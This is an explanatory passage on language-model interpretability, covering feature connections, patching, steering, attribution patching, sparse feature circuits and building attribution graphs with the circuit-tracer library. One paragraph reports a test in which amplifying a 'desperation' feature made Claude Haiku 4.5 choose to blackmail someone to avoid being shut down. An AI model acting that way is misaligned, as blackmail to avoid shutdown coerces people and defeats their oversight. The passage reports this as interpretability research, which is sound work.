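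They also estimated each weight's effect on the model's output. Removing the 70% of virtual weights with the smallest estimated effects raised the loss by only about 0.01. Choosing which weights to remove by size alone worked much worse, although one feature for Chinese text had large weights that were both sensible and useful.

Measuring these effects is too expensive in a large model, so Ameisen and colleagues used co-activation, which is how often and how strongly two features are active together. Their measure, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

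$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, counting tokens more heavily when the later feature is strongly active. Suppose a feature connects to three later ones:

| Later feature | Virtual weight | Average activation of the earlier feature | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, almost never active with it | 2 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
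| Related, often active with it | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Always active with it, but barely connected | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |

The accidental connection falls from first place to last. For the game feature, this reweighting removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee. But frequent co-activation can also move a tiny weight up the ranking, as the third row shows. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together and the measure is zero.

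Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid interference.

### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, tested whether these connections help to predict which features affect an answer. They began with two CLT features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" The two were in similar middle layers and had similar activating examples and top tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

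Ranking their connections by TWERA showed how the two features differ. The first led to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, and the second to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". This suggested that the first feature would matter if the model were asked for a hex code instead. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and inhibited the first feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

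They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates using different information about each. A normalised rank of 0 means it always put the correct feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank of the correct feature |
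|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and top tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Examples alone were barely better than guessing, and top tokens added almost nothing. Downstream features helped more, but even the best result was far from reliable. The sample is also so small that moving the correct feature up one place in a single group of three can change the average by about 0.05. Goel and colleagues chose groups whose examples and tokens looked alike, so the experiment doesn't show how useful token lists are for ordinary features. They present the work as preliminary.

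They also used the method on several features related to desperation, in a test where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Turning up that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 choose blackmail, and none of the others had this effect.

Downstream features show only the next step towards the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that adding up influence along multi-step paths predicted the effect of removing a feature better than direct attribution did.

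## Patching and steering features to test their effect

A feature's decoder direction and connections suggest how it affects the output. To test this, researchers change the feature's activation while the model is running and measure how the output changes. Patching replaces the activation with zero or with the value it has on other text, usually to test an explanation of something the model already does. Steering sets the activation to a chosen value, often a very high one, to make the model behave differently.

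### A patching experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether the sadness feature helps the model predict "sad" after *John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels*.

1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the respect under study, such as the same sentence with "dancing" instead of "alone". The other tokens then line up.
2. Choose an output measure, here the logit for "sad" minus the logit for "happy".
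3. Run both prompts and record the feature's activations. Suppose the feature is at 5 on "feels" in the first prompt and at 0 in the second.
4. Run the first prompt again with the feature set to 0 at that token, and let the later layers recompute.
5. Compare the output with that of the unpatched run. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the effect is −2.
6. Repeat with more prompt pairs, and with other features changed by a similar amount as controls.

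The second prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment can identify. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation identifies those that represent the language. Neither experiment identifies parts that behave the same way on the original prompt and the second one.

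They trust the logit difference most as an output measure. Probabilities are harder to interpret, because adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that only damages the model also moves the logit difference towards zero, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

### Choosing the replacement value

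Researchers use several replacement values, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares six of them. The table shows the four most relevant to features.

| Replacement | New value of the feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The other active features may never occur without this one |
| Mean | Its average over a dataset | The feature may almost never take this value |
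| Counterfactual | Its value on the contrasting prompt | The result depends on the prompt chosen |
| Resample | Its values on randomly drawn prompts, averaging the effects | Needs many runs |

Setting a whole attention or MLP output to zero typically takes a model outside its normal range, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out. Setting an SAE feature to zero is less drastic, since most features are off on most tokens. Setting it to its mean is less natural, because the feature may never take that value. For example, a feature that is on for 1% of tokens, always at strength 5, has a mean of 0.05 but is only ever 0 or 5.

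Mean and resample replacement can also give different answers. Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$, where $a$ is a feature that is 0 or 2 equally often. Its mean is 1, so mean replacement gives an output of 1. Resampling gives an output of 0 or 1 equally often, which averages 0.5.

A counterfactual value is usually the best choice for explaining why the model treats two prompts differently. Zero is more practical when there is no natural second prompt.

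### Keeping the reconstruction error

To edit a feature, the researcher has to turn the changed activations back into a vector that the model can use. The original vector is $x = b + W_{\text{dec}}z + e$. Changing $z$ to $z'$ and leaving everything else alone gives

$$x' = b + W_{\text{dec}}z' + e = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z).$$

For a single feature, this means adding $(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$ to the original vector. If $z'_i = z_i$, then $x' = x$ and the output stays exactly the same, which is a useful test of the code.

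It is a mistake to feed the model the edited reconstruction $b + W_{\text{dec}}z'$. This equals $x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z) - e$, so the edit also removes the error $e$, the part of $x$ that the dictionary missed. Suppose the logit difference is linear in $x$, with the feature contributing 0.5 and the error contributing 1.0. Zeroing the feature while keeping the error lowers the difference by 0.5, but using the edited reconstruction lowers it by 1.5. If the error contributed −0.5 instead, the two changes would cancel and the feature would seem to have no effect.

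Comparing the edited reconstruction with an unedited one removes this bias if the rest of the model is linear. Real models are nonlinear, so the comparison measures the feature's effect in a network already damaged by leaving out the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the error, but note that the edited vector can still be one the model would never produce.

### Estimating many patches at once

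Patching every active feature separately takes one run per feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It assumes that the output measure $m$ changes in a straight line as the feature changes:

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\,(z'_i - z_i) = (g \cdot d_i)(z'_i - z_i),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to $x$ on the original prompt. With $z'_i = 0$, this is the attribution used for John's sentence, with the opposite sign.

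The estimate fails when the gradient at the starting point differs from the gradient along the rest of the path. We can use $m = \min(a, 1)$ again and change the feature $a$ from 2 to 0. The gradient at $a = 2$ is 0, so the predicted change is $0 \times (0 - 2) = 0$. The true change is $\min(0, 1) - \min(2, 1) = -1$.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from the old value to the new one:

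$$\Delta_i \approx (z'_i - z_i) \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{\text{point } k}.$$

With ten evenly spaced points (1.9, 1.7 and so on down to 0.1), the gradient is 0 at the five points above 1 and 1 at the five below. The average gradient is 0.5, so the estimate is $0.5 \times (-2) = -1$, which is correct.

Real models have similar flat regions. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching often misses important attention queries and keys, because the softmax function that sets attention weights is nearly flat when one token receives almost all the attention. Attribution patching can also overestimate effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), its estimates for connections between components were on average about twice the measured effects and only weakly correlated with them ($R^2 = 0.27$).

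Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to nonlinearity in the layers after the patched component. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. It varied from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. They propose a second-order correction,

$$\Delta \approx g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

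where $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ holds the second derivatives of $m$. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B from 19.8% to 3.5% for a task about names, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% for factual recall. A single-step correction wouldn't help in the $\min(a, 1)$ example, because the second derivative at 2 is also zero.

These results concern attention heads and neurons. The approximation may be more accurate for SAE features, although most of the evidence comes from a small model. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) found it accurate for features in Pythia-70M except near the start of the model, where it underestimated effects. The paper used integrated gradients with ten points instead.

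The usual compromise is to estimate every effect and then measure the largest ones directly. This removes false positives but not false negatives, since a feature with a real effect but an estimate of zero is not measured. Measuring a random sample of the remaining features helps to find these. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) also used such a sample to correct the remaining estimates, adding the sample's median error to each. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17–26% less error than using the same computing time to check more of the largest estimates.

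### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find sets of features that together account for a behaviour. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and treated each feature and each reconstruction error, at each token, as a node in a graph. A sparse feature circuit consists of the nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, with the strongest connections between them. Including the errors shows how much of a behaviour depends on information the SAEs did not capture.

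They tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". To test a circuit $C$, they set every node outside it to its mean and measured

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its mean. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's average performance. To test completeness, they did the reverse, setting the circuit's nodes to their means and keeping the rest. This score should be close to 0, because anything higher means that the remaining nodes can still do part of the task. If the full model scores 4, the empty one 0, the circuit 3 and the remaining nodes 0.4, faithfulness is 0.75 and the score for the remaining nodes is 0.1.

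Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison favours the features, because the nodes include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector that can carry much more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely damaged the circuits. Marks and colleagues also had to raise the threshold for including nodes to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. The resulting 86-node circuit, for agreement across a relative clause, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it leaves most of the model's performance on these sentences unexplained.

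The method succeeded more clearly in removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. Researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to identify professions from biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They then found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, read each feature's examples and output tokens, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. The table shows accuracy on balanced data after they set those 55 to zero. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50% in the gender column.

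| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among four groups, which are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Removing 55 neurons raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%, even though Marks and colleagues chose the neurons using labels that separated gender from profession. This is good evidence that the features are useful for this task, but weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the edit could work even if the circuit doesn't fully explain how the classifier decides.

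### Successful patches that mislead

A patch can produce the predicted output through a route the model doesn't normally use, as in the three-number example from Lamsiyah and colleagues. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) found a real case in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a bottle of milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name and heads in layers 9 to 11 use it. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

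Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched this MLP's neurons for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name when they patched it from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A 100% reduction means that the model has no preference on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference |
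|---|---|
| All the neurons in the MLP | −8% |
| The direction they found | 46.7% |
| Only the part of the direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| Only the part that cannot | 0% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the model's preference. This can happen because the MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. As in the three-number example, the patch copied a difference that doesn't affect the output into a part of the direction that does affect it but normally hardly varies.

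The table also shows a way to detect this. If a patch loses most of its effect after the researcher removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, the original result was probably misleading. A direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream passed the equivalent test, with reductions of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after. They consider it unlikely that the MLP instead carries two real signals that normally cancel out, because they expect to find misleading directions in any MLP between two communicating components.

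SAEs usually read the residual stream or the MLP's output rather than its neurons, so this particular set of ineffective dimensions does not affect them. Patching SAE features can still create unnatural vectors. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model normally leaves unused or changes some behaviour that the experiment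 doesn't measure.

### Redundant features

A feature can matter even if removing it changes little. Suppose later layers produce "sad" if either of two features is on, and both are on in the original prompt. Removing one has no effect because the other is still on. Researchers can detect both features by patching in the other direction, copying activations from the original prompt into the altered one, where both are off. Restoring either feature then brings back "sad". If later layers need both features, removing either one changes the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore distinguish tests of whether a component is necessary from tests of whether it is sufficient.

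Later components can also make up for a missing one. *The Hydra Effect* found this self-repair in language models, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite it as showing about 70% compensation. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. Dictionaries may add their own redundancy when a concept splits into several features, which is another reason to patch related features together.

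### Are single-token features necessary?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested the effect of removing features on a large scale. They chose features that respond to a single word and its variants, because the expected effect is clear. They subtracted $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream wherever such a feature was active and measured the change in the word's logit. This subtraction leaves the reconstruction error in place.

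Removing these features lowered the logit significantly more than removing random features of similar strength in 178 of 208 layer tests, across seven combinations of model and SAE. The effect was usually small in early layers and grew with depth. For Google's SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Removing features in early layers caused more disruption in later layers.

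Drops of this size would rarely change the model's answer, so "necessary" is a strong word here. The test also measures the word's logit at positions where its feature is active. These positions often include the word itself, and a model seldom predicts the same word twice in a row.

The results also varied between collections of SAEs. Cho and colleagues projected the residual stream onto the vocabulary just after each removal and checked whether the word's rank stayed within twice its original value. It did for 96–98% of features in Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama-based models, but for only 62–71% of features in Gemma Scope, a collection for Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues conclude that other features compensate much more in Llama Scope and that training methods are the most likely cause. But the two collections cover different language models, so the models could also explain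 the gap. Either way, their advice to repeat causal tests when switching to another dictionary is sensible.

### Steering with a feature

Researchers steer a model by adding a feature's decoder direction or by fixing the feature's activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i.$$

In the first version, $m_i$ is usually the feature's maximum activation on a dataset, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The second, called clamping, sets the activation to $c$ whatever it was before. If the maximum is 5, steering at $\alpha = 2$ always adds $10\,d_i$, while clamping to 10 adds $10\,d_i$ when the feature is off and $5\,d_i$ when it is at 5. Researchers generally use the decoder direction because it is what the feature adds to the reconstruction. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains that the encoder direction may also reflect other signals, since it only has to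 detect the feature.

Steering usually requires strengths that never occur naturally. Templeton and colleagues steered at every token, typically with values between −10 and 10 times the feature's maximum. At 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. They suspected that large values were necessary because they changed only one feature, without activating the related features that normally accompany it. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that adding the direction can cause a behaviour, but gives little evidence about whether the feature causes it at ordinary strengths.

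The right steering strength differs between features, so researchers should choose it on one set of prompts, measure the results on another, and check for side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures whether steering has a consistent effect across contexts and how much it changes other features. Simple statistics of the feature partly predicted both, but the best predictors differed between models and dictionaries, so researchers would have to calibrate them for each new setting.

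### Do more interpretable features steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They compared each SAE's automated interpretation score with how well its features steered the model. A language model separately rated, from 0 to 2, how well the steered text expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so text that scores 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

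The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau_b$) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and was not significant at an L0 of 160 or more.

Wang and colleagues then looked for better features to steer with. They amplified each feature, measured the change in the log probability of the model's most likely next token, and kept features that caused a large change in either direction. The table compares this method with no selection and with an earlier method that favours features that promote their own output tokens when amplified.

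| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Promote their own output tokens | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change the model's confidence most | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new method improved on the earlier one by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper reports an average improvement of 52.52%, but that is the average difference, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over no selection. Wang and colleagues also kept whichever group of features steered best for each SAE, which probably raises the scores somewhat. The best average score was still low, at 0.399 out of 2.

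After this selection, the correlation with interpretability was only 0.08 and no longer significant ($p = 0.26$). The 95% intervals before and after selection (0.16 to 0.42 and −0.06 to 0.22) overlap slightly, so it isn't certain that selection weakened the correlation. A weak correlation is unsurprising because Chanin had already shown, by shuffling decoders, that interpretation scores don't depend on the decoder directions used for steering. Researchers who want to steer a model should therefore choose features by measuring their effects on the output, and use the labels only to narrow the search.

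## Building an attribution graph for one prompt

Patching measures how much a feature affects the output, but doesn't show the steps in between. An attribution graph shows those steps for one prompt, so a researcher can trace them from the prompt's words to the predicted token and then decide which features to patch. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method below using CLTs, but it also works with per-layer transcoders or raw neurons.

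### The local replacement model

When transcoders replace every MLP, their errors compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the resulting replacement model for the prompt under study, which gives a *local* replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides the residual stream.
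2. Replace each MLP with transcoder features.
3. At every layer and token, add the reconstruction error $e = y - \hat{y}$ as a constant, where $y$ is the real MLP output and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's version.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values.

Every activation and logit now matches the original model exactly. The error terms would produce this match for any dictionary, even a random one, so it is not evidence that the features are good. The match also holds only for this prompt, and it doesn't show whether the two models respond in the same way when a feature changes.

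Freezing attention and normalisation also makes the connections between features linear, so the direct effect of one feature on another can be calculated exactly. These direct effects become the graph's edges.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four types of node.

| Node | What it represents | Has incoming edges | Has outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The embedding of one token in the prompt | No | Yes |
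| Feature | One feature active at one token | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and token | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of a likely next token | Yes | No |

A feature active at three tokens has three nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges because nobody knows what produced them, so any path traced back to one ends there.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of the linear paths between them:

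$$E_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J^{\ell}\, w_t.$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $w_t$ is the target's encoder direction. The matrix $J^{\ell}$ adds up all the routes from the source's token at layer $\ell$ to the target's token and layer that use only residual connections and frozen attention heads. It leaves out routes through an MLP because other feature nodes account for them. A per-layer transcoder feature writes at one layer, so the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler version to trace how Gemma 3 4B processes images.

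If a path runs only along the residual stream, $J$ leaves the feature's decoder direction unchanged, so the path contributes the feature's activation times the virtual weight. A path to a different token must go through attention. Suppose a feature at "Digital" has an activation of 5, and one attention head at the last token gives "Digital" a weight of 0.4. If the head turns the feature's decoder direction into a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder direction is 1.5, this path contributes 5 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.

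For token and error nodes, the node's own vector replaces the activation and decoder direction. Apart from any bias terms, the total input to a feature is then the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s E_{s\to t}.$$

If $h_t$ is above the feature's threshold, it becomes the feature's activation.

One backward pass from a target node gives all the edges into it, so computing time grows with the number of active features. With roughly a hundred features active per token, even a short prompt can have millions of edges. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and compute incoming edges only for the nodes that seem most influential so far.

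### Measuring influence on the output

An edge measures only a direct effect, but a feature can also act through other features. Consider a small graph with one token, two features, one error node and one logit:

- Feature 1 receives 2 from the token and nothing else, so its activation is 2.
- Feature 2 receives 2 from feature 1 and 2 from the error node, so its activation is 4.
- The logit receives 3 from feature 2 and 1 from feature 1.

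Feature 2's edge into the logit is three times as large as feature 1's, but feature 1 also affects the logit indirectly by helping to activate feature 2.

To count both routes, take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total entering the same target. The inputs to each node then sum to 1. The logit gets 0.75 from feature 2 and 0.25 from feature 1, feature 2 gets 0.5 from feature 1 and 0.5 from the error, and feature 1 gets 1 from the token. Put these shares in a matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the matrix $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ of all three-step paths, and so on. Adding them gives the influence matrix:

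$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The series ends because edges never run backwards. The row of $B$ for the logit contains each node's influence on it:

| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Feature 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Token | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Error | 0 | 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |

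Feature 1 is therefore nearly as influential as feature 2. When a graph has several output nodes, the method averages the influences on them, weighted by each token's probability.

The token and the error node are the only starting points, so their influences sum to 1. The token's share, 0.625, is the graph's replacement score, the fraction of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt.

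Taking absolute values makes an inhibitory edge count as much as an excitatory one. Influence therefore measures a node's importance, and a researcher has to check the original edges to see whether the node raised or lowered the logit.

### Pruning

Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps as many of the top ones as fit within a chosen share of the total. The influences in the example sum to 2.375. A threshold of 0.85 keeps feature 2, feature 1 and the token, which together have 2.0/2.375 ≈ 84% of the influence, and removes the error node. The pruned graph then seems to show that feature 1 alone turned on feature 2, although half of feature 2's input is unexplained. To avoid hiding such gaps, Ameisen and colleagues count removed nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph.

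A second step prunes the edges between the remaining nodes. It scores each edge by multiplying its normalised share by the influence of the node it enters, and keeps the highest-scoring edges. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges by hand. These typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

The table shows how the node threshold affects a graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Completeness is the average share of a node's input that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

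| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 removes 181 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17. Lowering it further to 0.7 removes only 28 more nodes and reduces completeness by another 0.12. The default is a sensible starting point, but a higher threshold is worth returning to if a path seems to be missing a step.

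Sparser transcoders also produce smaller graphs. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025) found that combining them with pruning worked best on GPT-2. It recommends training transcoders with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest. Skip transcoders reconstructed GPT-2's MLP outputs better than plain ones but generally did not improve the replacement score, so Google's advice to use them for tracing circuits may not suit every model.

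### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and many of the nodes have similar roles. Researchers therefore group related nodes by hand into supernodes.

How to group features depends on the prompt. In a prompt about a made-up organisation called the National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. When the model is writing the organisation's acronym, only the word's first letter matters, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The differences between the features might matter for a question about what the organisation does.

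Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They sometimes include a feature that usually means something else if it shares the relevant property, such as one in their "Michael Jordan" supernode that fires more strongly on the word "synergy". The edge between two supernodes is a weighted average of the connections between their members, with more weight on target features that receive most of their input from outside their own supernode.

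Grouping also makes up for features that are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A single "say 'during'" supernode can represent the same step in each graph, even though the features in it differ between graphs. But the choice of features is subjective, and a tidy diagram can hide those the researcher left out.

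### Reading the "DAG" graph

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The organisation doesn't exist, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym. "DAG" is a single token, so one graph covers all three letters.

The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word are active at that word, and attention carries their output to the end of the prompt. There it activates features that promote the word's first letter in the correct position. These features form the supernode "say D_" for "Digital", where the underscore stands for another letter, and "say _A" for "Analytics". Features for completions that start with "DA" combine these two letters. A "say DAG" feature then combines all three paths and raises the logit for "DAG".

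The word supernodes also have direct edges to the logit. These edges represent routes through attention heads but no further MLP, so the model can promote the answer without the "say" features.

Two other groups relate to the format. One is active inside any acronym, and the other is active after an N at the start of an acronym. Both have positive edges to the logit, which helps explain why the model writes an acronym at all and why it continues from the N instead of starting again.

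"National" has very little influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show. The graph also doesn't explain how the last token came to attend to the other three words.

They tested this account by reversing the sign of each supernode's activations in the original model. Reversing a word's features weakened the features for its first letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Direct effects are almost certain to appear here because attention stays frozen, so effects further along a path are better evidence. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the logit, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. The effect of reversal was minor partly because "say _A" contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six.

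### Automatic grouping

Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five activating passages and its output tokens, then sort the descriptions into supernodes. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model was given a supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the feature that belonged to the supernode. It was right 80.8% of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 66.6% for human groups. This test favours the automatic method, because that method formed its groups from the same kind of description. When the language model instead picked out passages that activate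 the group's features, the scores were almost equal, at 81.7% and 81.8%.

The method also found a supernode for the unstated middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The method does not use the graph's edges, so it cannot test whether the members of a group have the same role in the computation.

*ADAG* (2026) groups features by their edges instead. It measures how similar two features' inputs are and how similar their effects on the output are, then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. If two features have an input similarity of 0.9 but opposite effects, their effect similarity counts as 0, so the combined score is also 0. An ordinary average would be 0.45, which might put them in the same group even though their effects cancel. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe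 Prompting* (2025) groups features that have the same role and name, and names many of them after the token where they are most active.

These methods are useful for a first draft, but a researcher should still check the supernodes on the path that supports the conclusion.

### Making a graph with circuit-tracer

The open-source Python library circuit-tracer implements the whole method except for training the transcoders. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe a workflow along these lines:

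1. Load a model together with a matching set of transcoders.
2. Compute the graph for a prompt. The library starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if these cover 95% of the probability.
3. Prune the graph and open it in a browser.
4. Work back from the output, reading each feature's activating examples and output tokens. Label the important nodes and group them into supernodes.
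5. Set selected features to new values, rerun the model and compare the result with the graph's prediction.

Hanna and colleagues used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B and got the same result. They took the California features from a graph for Oakland and set them to ten times their original value, and they multiplied the Texas features by −4.

Graphs for larger open models can show subtler steps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examined why Qwen3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Features for "accountant" were already active and fed into features that promote "a" or "an", so the model had represented the noun before outputting the article.

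Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, now maintains the library. The table lists the models from PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page and Decode Research's *Releases* up to version 0.5.0 (April 2026).

| Model | Available transcoders |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer; CLTs with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer; CLTs for the smallest models |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer; CLT |
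| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Per-layer, with TopK |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | CLT |

Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from a token to the logit had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The free version of Google Colab provides enough memory for Gemma 2 2B. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads them only when needed. Longer prompts take more time and memory because they activate more features. By default the library includes at most 7,500 feature nodes.

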